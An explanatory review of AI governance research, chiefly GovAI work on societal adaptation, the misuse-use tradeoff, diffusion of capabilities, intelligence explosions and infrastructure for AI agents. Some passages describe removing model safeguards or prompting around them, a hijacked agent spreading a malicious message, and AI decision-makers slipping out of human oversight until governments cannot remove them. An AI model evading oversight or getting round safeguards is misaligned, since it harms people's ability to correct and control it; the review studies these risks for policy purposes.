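| Step | In the example | Type of intervention | What someone could do |
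|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing messages | Development | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Diffusion | Release it in stages and cut off customers who break the rules |
| Use | A criminal has the model write to employees of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance | Make employees' names and contact details harder to find |
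| Initial harm | An employee falls for it, and the criminal gets into the company's files | Defense | Train staff, flag suspicious emails and restrict access to sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and more people die | Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones |

The first two interventions modify capabilities and the last three are adaptive. Punishing criminals happens after a crime, but it counts as avoidance because its main effect on the chain is to deter future crimes. A remedy may also need preparation long before the harm. For example, the manufacturer has to plant its false documents before anyone steals them.

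To see how the adaptive measures combine, suppose criminals run 200 such campaigns a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected annual loss is $20 million. Avoidance reduces the number of campaigns, defense reduces the success rate, and remedy reduces the damage per success. Halving any one of these saves $10 million, and halving all three cuts the loss to $2.5 million.

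Remedy is of little use when the damage is permanent. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post about the paper, Bernardi tells a version of the story in which the criminals want money. Insurance or a compensation scheme can then repay some or all of the loss. But once a foreign state has learned how a missile works, that knowledge can't be taken back, so protection in the weapons version depends almost entirely on avoidance and defense. Bernardi and colleagues recognize that some harm may be irreversible, especially if a problem goes unchecked even for a short time. Their example is job losses that lead to mass discontent and instability, which would be harder to fix than the first stages of automation. However, their categories don't separate reversible from irreversible harm, even though this distinction largely determines how far a government can rely on remedies.

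### Why restrictions on capabilities are not enough

Bernardi and colleagues first argue that control over AI capabilities will weaken as the number of developers grows. Training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, and by 2024 an estimated 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3. A rule for every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually apply to small firms and perhaps private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think this would be impractical and undesirable, though they accept that rules for only the most capable models of the day may stay feasible.

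They also argue that safeguards fail. Some developers leave them out, as the French company Mistral did with some of its models so that users could test and refine their own. Anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after Meta offered them to researchers on request. Even users without the weights can sometimes get around a model's restrictions through prompting.

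Finally, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Removing knowledge of viruses from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists working on diseases. Similarly, publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study the model and newcomers compete, but people have also used published models to make sexual images of others without their consent. If society can limit the harm in other ways, it can leave more of this access open.

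The first two arguments show that dangerous capabilities will get past restrictions. The third depends on adaptation being able to cope with those capabilities, which the first two don't show.

### The tradeoff between use and misuse

The third argument builds on earlier work at GovAI. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders legitimate use, which they call the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They assess it by multiplying two ratios:

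Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse / average effect on a use)

The paper's verbal description of targetedness inverts this second ratio, but the formula gives the sensible reading. Multiplying the ratios gives the harm a measure prevents divided by the benefit it destroys, so a measure is worthwhile only if the result is above 1. This result does not include the measure's running costs, which also count against it.

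Suppose one in every 1,000 emails written with a chatbot is a phishing message, and a phishing message does 200 times as much harm as an ordinary email does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.2. Suppose also that the developer blocks every email that a filter flags, and that the filter catches 26 percent of phishing messages and wrongly flags 9 percent of ordinary emails, the same rates as OpenAI's early detector of AI-written text. The Targetedness Ratio is then 2.9 and the product of the two ratios is 0.58, so the filter does more harm than good. To break even, it would have to block phishing messages at five times the rate at which it blocks ordinary emails.

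Restrictions on a model are often badly targeted because the developer can't see enough of the context. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the network's own security team. Measures applied closer to the harm can use more information. Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest that the best protection against spear phishing may be at the receiving end, such as software that detects when a sender's address closely resembles one in the recipient's contacts.

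Anderljung and Hazell support restricting capabilities when later measures are inadequate, the possible harm is large and a well-targeted restriction exists. Their clearest case comes from two researchers who, in 2021, reversed a setting in drug discovery software so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within hours, the software, running on a 2015 laptop, had generated more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Protecting everyone from unknown poisons would be very hard, so Anderljung and Hazell would limit access to such models and have their owners log the outputs.

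They add that controls on chemical ingredients and synthesis services probably matter even more. In 2023 they classified these controls as restrictions on capabilities, because a poisoner needs chemicals as well as AI. Under the 2024 framework, the same controls count as avoidance, a form of adaptation, because they don't restrict the AI itself. Anderljung co-wrote both papers, so some of the apparent move from restriction toward adaptation is a change in terminology.

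### Elections and infrastructure

Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to three threats. In the first, people use AI to make fake videos and messages that change what voters believe, and as a result an election no longer reflects what voters want. Governments could make such interference a crime, and social networks could ask users to prove they are human. Records of a photograph's origin and edits would help voters recognize real photographs. In extreme cases a government could hold the election again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for some votes. That would replace a bad result, but voters who believed the fakes might still believe them.

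In the second, terrorists use AI to attack a power grid or another essential system. They may be more willing to do this than a government because they fear retaliation less. States could cooperate to track and prosecute them (avoidance), use AI to find and patch flaws first (defense), and give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid (remedy). The framework fits this case well because the attack, the damage and its consequences are separate events, and different people can prepare for each.

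However, remedies for one system can depend on another. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. A planner who followed the chain of harm only for airports could miss this dependence.

### Loss of control to AI decision-makers

In the third threat, which requires no hostile user, company boards, ministries and armed forces hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. The work becomes so hard to check that people need AI to audit it too. Bernardi and colleagues identify the initial harm as AI making high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The eventual impact could be a number of very bad decisions, a population that can no longer manage without AI, or an existential catastrophe.

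They suggest keeping AI out of some high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. For defense, they suggest audits, protection for whistleblowers and a human in the loop for certain decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for nuclear launches. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles.

This case fits the framework poorly. Growing reliance on AI is both the use and the initial harm, but Bernardi and colleagues define an initial harm as, roughly, an event that would by default leave someone worse off or violate their rights. An AI system that sets bus timetables well without supervision does neither. By that definition, the harm comes later, when an AI system makes a decision that hurts someone.

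They acknowledge in a footnote that "operation" would be a more general word than "use", because an AI system outside human control may have no user. Changing the word doesn't solve the practical problem, since the threat of punishment deters only people or organizations that have something to lose. One of their suggested defenses is to make AI act as people wish even when nobody can supervise it effectively. Most researchers would call this alignment, and it changes the AI system itself. The remedy would work only if governments still had the power to remove an AI decision-maker, but the scenario includes the gradual loss of that power.

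Other supporters of adaptation have been more cautious about relying on it against AI takeover. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner recommends adaptation against terrorists and hackers. She is much less hopeful that it would help against AI takeover, because people have long experience with the misuse of powerful tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, build partly on the adaptation paper to measure how well countries could cope with AI-related risks. They considered including loss of control but left it out because the necessary definitions "remain underdeveloped".

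The framework is more useful early on, when a hospital or an army is deciding whether to hand a particular task to AI. Even then, competition may push each organization to do so, which makes common rules more promising than relying on each one to hold back.

### The adaptation cycle and nine recommendations

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. Society identifies and assesses a risk, then finds and compares possible responses, and then implements the best ones and measures whether they work. They define *resilience* as society's capacity to keep doing this. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. They use "adaptation" only for the last of these, meaning changes that leave a society less vulnerable to the next shock.

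The first step depends on early information. Reports of large training runs can indicate where new capabilities may appear, tests can reveal them before release, and data on usage and incidents can show what happens afterward. The second step sometimes requires an invention, such as the airbag for car crashes. The third can fail even when the answer is well known, as when societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. Bernardi and colleagues blame such delays on a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor coordination between countries.

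The framework leads to nine recommendations. To understand the risks, governments should fund work to measure and predict them and set up incident reporting, and independent assessors should examine high-stakes systems. To put measures into practice, companies should release frontier models in stages, educators and journalists should help people understand what AI can do, and governments may need to outlaw certain harmful uses. The three more strategic recommendations are to use AI for defense, cooperate internationally and invest enough money in adaptation.

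More than half of these depend on AI developers. Staged release appears elsewhere in the paper as a diffusion intervention, so it isn't adaptation by the paper's definition. Developers would also have to test their models before release and let outsiders assess them, and the main example of international cooperation is joint testing of frontier models.

In the framework, testing provides information for the first step of the cycle, and staged release gives everyone else time for the other two. But if governments can't oversee a growing number of developers, they also can't make all of them release models in stages. The plan works best while new capabilities appear first at a few cooperative companies. Even their cooperation was doubtful in 2024, when the UK AI Safety Institute had reportedly not received access to frontier models before release.

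Road safety, one of the paper's precedents, is similarly ambiguous. Bernardi notes in his post that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and campaigns against drunk driving are clearly adaptation. But manufacturers also added seat belts, crumple zones and airbags, whose closest equivalent in AI is a safeguard that the developer builds into the model. The paper gives airbags as an example of technology that helps society adapt, while the post lists them separately from "societal adaptations". The fall in deaths is therefore weak evidence for what society can achieve without manufacturers' help.

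The framework also leaves open who should pay for adaptation. In the diesel van example, adaptation would mean air filters for the residents, but the van's owner would have no more reason to replace the van unless the owner had to buy the filters. Bengio and colleagues note that, for similar reasons, AI developers have little incentive to invest in resilience. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the question to companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not they train the underlying models, on the grounds that these companies also make society more vulnerable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that resilience has to be fair, which means considering who is harmed as well as who benefits.

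### How far the climate analogy goes

Bernardi and colleagues compare capability-modifying interventions to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to preparing for the climate change that happens anyway, which explains why a society might need both. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) also describes the spread of AI as more like climate change than the nuclear bomb, because many self-interested actors gradually add to a shared risk.

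The causes of harm are less alike. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI often contributes to harm far more indirectly and unpredictably than carbon dioxide contributes to warming. AI also changes faster than the climate. Criminals will look for ways around a new spam filter, while the sea doesn't adapt to a flood wall, so defenses against misuse can become ineffective much sooner.

Climate policy is also a less encouraging precedent than the paper suggests. The paper cites an estimate that 27 percent of all climate finance goes to adaptation, but this figure probably covers only money from developed to developing countries. The OECD puts adaptation's share of that money at around 25 percent in both 2023 and 2024. Worldwide, 94 percent of climate finance went to cutting emissions in 2023, according to the Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025).

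The framework would be better if it distinguished between soft and hard limits to adaptation, as climate research does. Down To Earth's *The report calls for accelerated actions to bridge funding gap* explains that adaptation reaches a *soft limit* when the means to prevent damage are not yet available, for example because a community lacks money or working institutions, and a *hard limit* when no adaptation could prevent the damage. A hospital that can't afford security staff faces a soft limit, which more funding could move, while an arms manufacturer whose secrets a foreign state has already read faces a hard limit.

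### Choosing between restriction and adaptation

Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about how likely or important their three threats are, or about the merits of the measures they list. They want to help people think of possible responses, and a fair comparison would need far more detail. But a government with a limited budget also has to decide which threats to prepare for and when to restrict a capability instead of adapting to it.

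The two approaches affect each other's value. In the spear phishing example, a restriction that prevented half the campaigns would save $10 million a year if society had not adapted. If avoidance, defense and remedy had each already halved their part of the problem, the same restriction would save only $1.25 million. Economists describe climate adaptation and emission cuts as substitutes for the same reason, according to *Power Couple?* (2026), and some worry about an "adaptation moral hazard", in which the prospect of adapting weakens efforts to cut emissions.

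Anderljung and Hazell offer ratios as one way to decide, but they note that someone still has to estimate the numbers. Gandhi and colleagues suggest measuring a country's vulnerability, its ability to respond to a shock and its longer-term policies. If a country coped well with cyberattacks, developers might give less priority to a model's offensive cyber skills. A trial on Australia found gaps in medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce, but without a baseline they couldn't tell whether the country was resilient enough. And a model published on the internet is available everywhere, so Australia's defenses would do little for a more vulnerable country.

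In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that measures need stronger justification if they act on predicted harm, burden people who didn't cause it or bypass normal lawmaking. Resilience usually meets this standard more easily than a ban on releasing models. They also see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this is a weakness if those companies should pay for the damage.

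The main worry in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* is that readers will take the paper as a reason to put less effort into capability-modifying interventions, which it still treats as crucial. It warns that successful adaptation should not leave developers free to take risks with their releases. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) cites it for an argument that could be used to justify such risks. A developer might claim that its models are safe on balance, even if people misuse them, because they make society robust enough. This could be true of a model that mainly helped defenders. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks, so for now a developer would struggle to prove it.

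## Whether adaptation can keep pace with the spread of AI

Most adaptive measures take months or years to put in place, so they work best if a dangerous capability stays for a while with the few developers who can afford to create it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim (then at GovAI) and Nicholas Brown, offers a simple model of that interval.

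### Why a capability spreads while its first developer stays ahead

In the model, a developer spends *i* dollars on computing power for training. Chips turn the money into a number of operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

*p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*))

Here *f<sub>h</sub>* stands for the hardware and *f<sub>a</sub>* for the algorithms. As both improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the *performance effect*, and this helps the biggest spender too.

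Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion to train the first model that can do some dangerous task, and the cost of matching that model falls by 75 percent a year. Matching it costs $250 million after one year, about $63 million after two and about $1 million after five, which a small group can afford. But if the laboratory still spends $1 billion a year, its newest model by then would have cost about $1 trillion to train at the start.

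The wait in years is log *R* / log *k*, where *R* is how many times more the laboratory spent and *k* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. A faster fall shortens every wait:

| Who wants to match the $1 billion model | Cost falls 75% a year | Cost falls 88% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A company with $60 million | 2 years | 1 year 4 months |
| A group with $1 million | 5 years | 3 years 3 months |

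The first column is close to the older evidence. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 73 percent a year. The second column uses a newer estimate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend has continued, the two gains together cut costs by about 88 percent a year.

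The wait is often shorter than either column shows, because a developer can publish a finished model and spare others the cost of training one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that models with public weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. The wait therefore depends heavily on what a few well-funded developers decide to publish.

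Some dangerous models may take little computation to train, even when they are first developed. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Society might have almost no time to adapt before a specialized biological model that needs so little computation spreads.

The leaders can also lose their advantage when performance on a task reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can no longer improve it much. If an offensive skill reached such a ceiling, defenders with the best model would have little technical edge over attackers with an older one, although the defenders could still run many more copies of their model.

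Pilz and colleagues call the time between a dangerous capability's discovery and its spread to malicious users a "critical period". Outsiders can use this period to prepare only once they know about the capability. Developers now run their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the period may begin well before the public sees the model. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require leading developers to share what they find.

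### Whether AI research is getting faster

All these intervals would change if AI sped up AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) describes an intelligence explosion as years of progress happening in months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but companies could copy an AI system that does research and run the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build better successors. According to the same piece, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

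That share is rising fast, but 26 percent is still far too low for explosive growth if the remaining work limits total output. In the task model from the section on growth, with an elasticity of 0.5, free automation of 26 percent of tasks raises output at most 1.8-fold.

Evidence about how fast AI is improving differs between companies. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

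In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Both findings could be right, since the companies and their measures differ. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the change was very recent.

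In the GovAI paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines when AI progress would keep accelerating, producing an intelligence explosion, even with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. AI would have to become able to do more research tasks and need less computation for the tasks it already does, and both would have to improve fast enough. Fast improvement in one can't make up for slow improvement in the other. Tadepalli finds that the first is probably improving fast enough, while the second is at the borderline. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations that draw the uncertain numbers at random. Better data on efficiency would do the most to reduce this uncertainty, but much of that data belongs to AI companies.

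Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, in which capability would become infinite at a definite date, is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. It requires the time between generations of AI to shrink rapidly toward zero. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into two years. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and so on, growth is still faster than exponential, but ten generations take about three years and capability never becomes infinite. A training run or safety test that always took several weeks would rule out the extreme version. Even so, many generations of AI could pass while a regulator spent three years writing a rule.

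Faster research would not necessarily shorten the wait before a capability spreads. If algorithms improved twice as fast for everyone while chips kept improving at their present rate, every wait in the table would shrink by somewhat less than half. If the leading company kept its discoveries secret, costs would fall no faster for anyone else, and the company would pull further ahead. Society would then have about as long as before to prepare for criminals with a given capability, but it would face a company whose models were changing much faster.

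GovAI's piece predicts that an intelligence explosion would create urgent problems for oversight. For example, if AI raised the number of experiments at a company tenfold and the number of human reviewers stayed the same, each reviewer would have to check ten times as much or hand the checking to AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that developers already use AI for such checking, which makes it harder for them to tell whether their own safety process works. Governments would be further behind, since they see the most capable models last.

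Forecasts have so far given little warning. In a study described in GovAI's annual report for 2025, language models had already passed thresholds in biology that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

### Infrastructure for AI agents

GovAI's most concrete contribution to preparing for these systems concerns *AI agents*, which plan and carry out tasks such as booking a flight. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares them to drivers. Training drivers makes roads safer, but roads also need traffic lights, license plates and speed cameras. *Agent infrastructure*, the equivalent for AI, consists of technical systems and shared rules outside the agents that shape how they deal with everyone else. It has three functions.

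The first is attribution, or linking an agent's actions to someone who can answer for them. If an agent makes a phone call, the call could include a link to the person who controls the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold that person's name and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a fraud investigation. Anonymity would still be harder to keep, which could discourage whistleblowers.

Another function is to shape interactions. A shop's website could give agents a channel separate from the one human customers use. If a malicious message hijacked one agent and made it pass the message on to others, the shop could close the agents' channel while people went on buying. This works only if most agents use the channel. Chan and colleagues think they would if it were easier to use than a website designed for people, but agents are getting better at using ordinary websites, so this incentive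 may not last.

The third function is to detect and repair harm. A bank could reverse the payments that a hijacked agent made, as it does with fraudulent card payments. Some harm, such as an injury from a robot, can't be undone. Easy reversals could also make users and developers careless, so Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with a deductible, which would leave users and developers to pay part of the cost.

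Badly designed infrastructure can make things worse. Chan and colleagues also propose certifying agents' behavior, and they cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Eighteen months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* found uneven progress. Developers had come closest to agreeing on how to identify agents, although some popular agents still ignored the files that list which parts of a website automated visitors should avoid. Common protocols for communication between agents were also emerging. Tools for detecting and repairing harm were less mature and mostly worked inside a single company's system. This roughly fits commercial incentives, because a shared protocol helps a company sell its agents and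 a way to cancel their transactions may not. It is also unfortunate because, as Chan and colleagues had pointed out, a way to reverse agents' actions is useful even if few others adopt it, whereas an identity system needs wide recognition.

### Measuring how well a country could cope

A government that wanted to prepare would need to know where it was weak. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, proposes indicators for two kinds of attack. It comes from researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two technology companies. These are some of its suggestions:

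| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on digital services, severity of past attacks | Population density, access to materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity: means to respond right after a shock | Number of security professionals, how widely organizations install patches | Emergency plans, medical stockpiles |
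| Adaptive capacity: policies that reduce risk over the longer term | Training of future security staff, standards for infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, equipment standards |

"Adaptive capacity" here describes a country's policies, while in Manning and Aguirre's index it describes workers' means of getting through a job loss. The framework also uses general indicators, such as tax revenue as a share of the economy, because a poor or badly run state will struggle with any shock.

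Indicators like these are easier to collect than to interpret. Gandhi and colleagues suggest estimating the number of security professionals in a country by counting the people there with accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but most programmers don't work in security. For biology, their trial on Australia relied on the 2021 Global Health Security Index. The 2019 edition ranked the United States first in the world, and more than a million people there then died of COVID-19. Stockpiles and plans evidently matter less if leaders and the public don't use them well.

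AI also changes faster than the data are updated. When the trial was published in 2025, its main source on health was four years old, which is several times the lag between closed and public models. Gandhi and colleagues describe their framework as a snapshot and suggest adding data over time. A government might learn more from regular exercises in which hospitals or power companies rehearse an attack.

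### Programs, money and GovAI's plans

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made societal resilience its fourth area of research, beside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems and controlling them, because, it argues, the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. The chapter calls for better monitoring of how people use AI, infrastructure for agents, and shared incident reporting, like that of aircraft manufacturers, which pool accident data even though they compete. It also calls for measuring how far companies have automated AI research and whether safety work is keeping up. These proposals draw on work by GovAI researchers.

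Most of the research this agenda calls for has not been done yet. According to the document, researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act, and more research would not have solved that problem.

Public funding for adaptation has been modest. In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, opened an £8.5 million grant program for research on making society safer as AI spreads, with up to £200,000 per project. The program is slightly smaller than GovAI's budget for 2025. Philanthropy could provide far more. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and to "technical solutions to AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money between them. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI,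 so how much it can spend on protecting people from AI depends on how well OpenAI does.

In an estimate summarized in GovAI's annual report, Luca Righetti supposes that AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1 percent, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths or about $100 billion a year. The forecasters who reviewed the work were very uncertain about such numbers. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, a measure that removed 1 percent of the added risk would be worth about $1 billion a year, roughly 90 times the budget of the entire British program.

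GovAI's plans for 2026 included new work on AI resilience, which it defines as "increasing society's ability to handle negative impacts from AI", and on the effects of automating AI research. It hoped to expand its research team by 25 to 50 percent to cover these and other subjects. The work on automating AI research has had more visible results, including the piece on an intelligence explosion and Tadepalli's paper. GovAI's work on how workers would cope with losing their jobs also fits its definition of resilience, but it began earlier and GovAI classifies it as economics.

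### Slow adoption or too little time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think societies have more time to adapt than these forecasts suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that after a capability is invented, companies still have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work, which can take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to reorganize their buildings and staff. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore make resilience the main aim of policy. They add that restricting AI to a few actors is a brittle approach, because a single leak can defeat it.

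Their argument is convincing for harms that come from large organizations using AI badly. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI system has that long to find the system's faults. The argument is weaker for misuse, because criminals can use AI sooner than large organizations can. Slow adoption may even help criminals, since the hospital will also be slow to adopt new defenses, as many organizations are with software patches.

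The opposite view is that AI could advance faster than any institution can adapt, so governments should slow development before they rely on adaptation. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that leading AI scientists warn the world isn't ready for an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Institutions would then face many new technologies at once, and a law that took three years to pass might be out of date before it took effect.

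How much time a slowdown would give society to adapt depends on which parts of AI development slow. Pilz and colleagues warn that if the leading developers pause, costs keep falling for everyone else, so more developers can build the dangerous model. In the earlier example, a pause in training larger models would delay new dangers, but the company with $60 million would still catch up with the existing model in two years, and the defenders' better models would stop improving in the meantime. If the pause also halved the pace at which algorithms and chips improved, the company would need four years. Slowing that progress would require limits on research as well as on large training runs, and research is much harder for a government to observe than a data center.

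A pause would also need preparation, because countries would have to agree on its terms and how to check compliance. They might not have a clear signal of when to start. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded in January 2026 that experts with different assumptions interpret the same evidence on automated AI research differently, so new data may not settle their disagreement. Extreme scenarios may therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes developing precise red lines for AI research. If governments agreed on these beforehand, they could act when a company crossed one, even if experts still disagreed about what would follow.

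## How the centre's framing changed between 2018 and 2026

In GovAI's early years, its researchers mostly asked how competition and weak institutions could make AI dangerous. By 2024 some of them were asking how to limit the harm from AI that had already spread. This newer question grew out of GovAI's work on regulating frontier models, and it changed the centre's emphasis without replacing the older question. Two essays that Dafoe wrote in 2020 and 2022 already contain parts of both.

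### Three pictures of advanced AI

Dafoe wrote the 2020 essay mainly for longtermists, who give great weight to how their choices affect the distant future. Many of them pictured one or a few machines far more intelligent than any person. Dafoe calls this the *superintelligence perspective* and adds two others. In the *AI ecology perspective*, many different systems compete and cooperate, and together surpass people without any single machine taking over. In the *general-purpose technology perspective*, even mundane AI can change wages, surveillance and warfare, much as steam power and electricity changed the economy.

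These pictures call for different work. Someone who expects superintelligence soon should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, but if mundane AI is what reshapes society, the work needs a much wider range of social scientists, because existing institutions will strongly influence the result. Dafoe wanted people working on all three. He argued that even those who care only about existential risk should study *risk factors*, conditions that make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. He compared this to preventing cancer, where policies against smoking can do more good than chemotherapy.

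He also kept the structural perspective from the 2019 essay, with the combustion engine as a new example. The engine led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to name anyone who could have prevented them by behaving better.

Dafoe comes closest to the later work on adaptation when he discusses the purpose of research. He estimated that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research lies outside its findings, in benefits such as trained experts, contacts and credibility. He expected any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead to fail. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. But the outcome of the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, misunderstandings and individuals such as Bernard Baruch, who in Dafoe's view argued badly for the American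 plan.

Dafoe therefore wanted experts who could adjust a plan when the time came. Bernardi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole society when they define resilience as the capacity to adapt. Dafoe gives no data for the 80 percent figure, and as the director of a research centre he has an obvious interest in it.

### Institutions that fit the problem

Dafoe wrote *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses* for an Oxford handbook in 2022, after he had moved to DeepMind. The chapter keeps the four dangers of the 2018 agenda but widens totalitarianism to include inequality and social upheaval. Dafoe still treats AI as a general-purpose technology, but now also as an information technology, like the printing press, and an intelligence technology. He counts bureaucracies, markets and corporations as intelligence technologies too, because they solve problems on people's behalf.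 They can also escape control, as Enron did when it misrepresented its finances. Dafoe concludes that controlling AI resembles the old political problem of controlling armies and companies, for which societies have only patchwork solutions.

For any new problem, Dafoe would ask who bears the externalities and whether an institution has the reach, legitimacy, competence and influence to deal with them. Traffic safety agencies are a fairly good fit for self-driving cars, although they would have to learn to test software in simulators and prepare for someone hacking a whole fleet. His discouraging example is a free digital library of old books. It would clearly benefit the public, and people are willing to scan the books, but Congress has not updated copyright law to allow it.

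Dafoe calls such changes *institutional adaptation*, which is broader than societal adaptation in GovAI's later work, so the use of "adaptation" in both is weak evidence that they share an idea. If a new regulator stopped a company from releasing a model, Dafoe could count the regulator as institutional adaptation, while Bernardi and colleagues would call its decision a capability-modifying intervention.

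Dafoe expects institutions to fit worst where great powers compete for security, because no higher authority governs them. He estimates the danger with the *war of attrition*, a game in which two players keep raising the risk until one gives up. On average, each player takes on risk equal to a third of what winning is worth. For example, if each player's value for winning is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value is 1/2 and the average risk is 1/6.

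Dafoe reasons that leaders who cared as much about winning as about avoiding nuclear war would race up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war, though this figure is an average and the risk could go higher. In the example, a player who values winning at 1 gives up half of that value on average. Dafoe also thinks real leaders could do worse than the model's rational players, because they may be proud or each believe that the other side is the reckless one.

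### Why the checking stopped, and what to do about it

The structural perspective and societal adaptation lead to different questions about the same event. Suppose several banks use AI to decide who gets a loan, and each pays people to check the decisions. The checking costs each bank $10 million a year and prevents $15 million of damage, of which $4 million would fall on the bank and $11 million on its applicants. A bank that stops checking saves $10 million and loses $4 million, so it can undercut its rivals, which soon stop checking too. Competition then forces the banks to pass the $6 million on to borrowers as cheaper loans. No bank ends up richer, but a bank that resumed checking alone would have costs $6 million higher than its rivals'. For each bank, the public gains $6 million in cheaper loans and loses $11 million from the damage to applicants.

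Someone who takes the structural perspective would ask what made this likely and find that the banks bear too little of the damage. If the law made each bank pay the full $15 million, checking would be worth its cost again. Persuading the managers of one bank to be more careful would achieve little.

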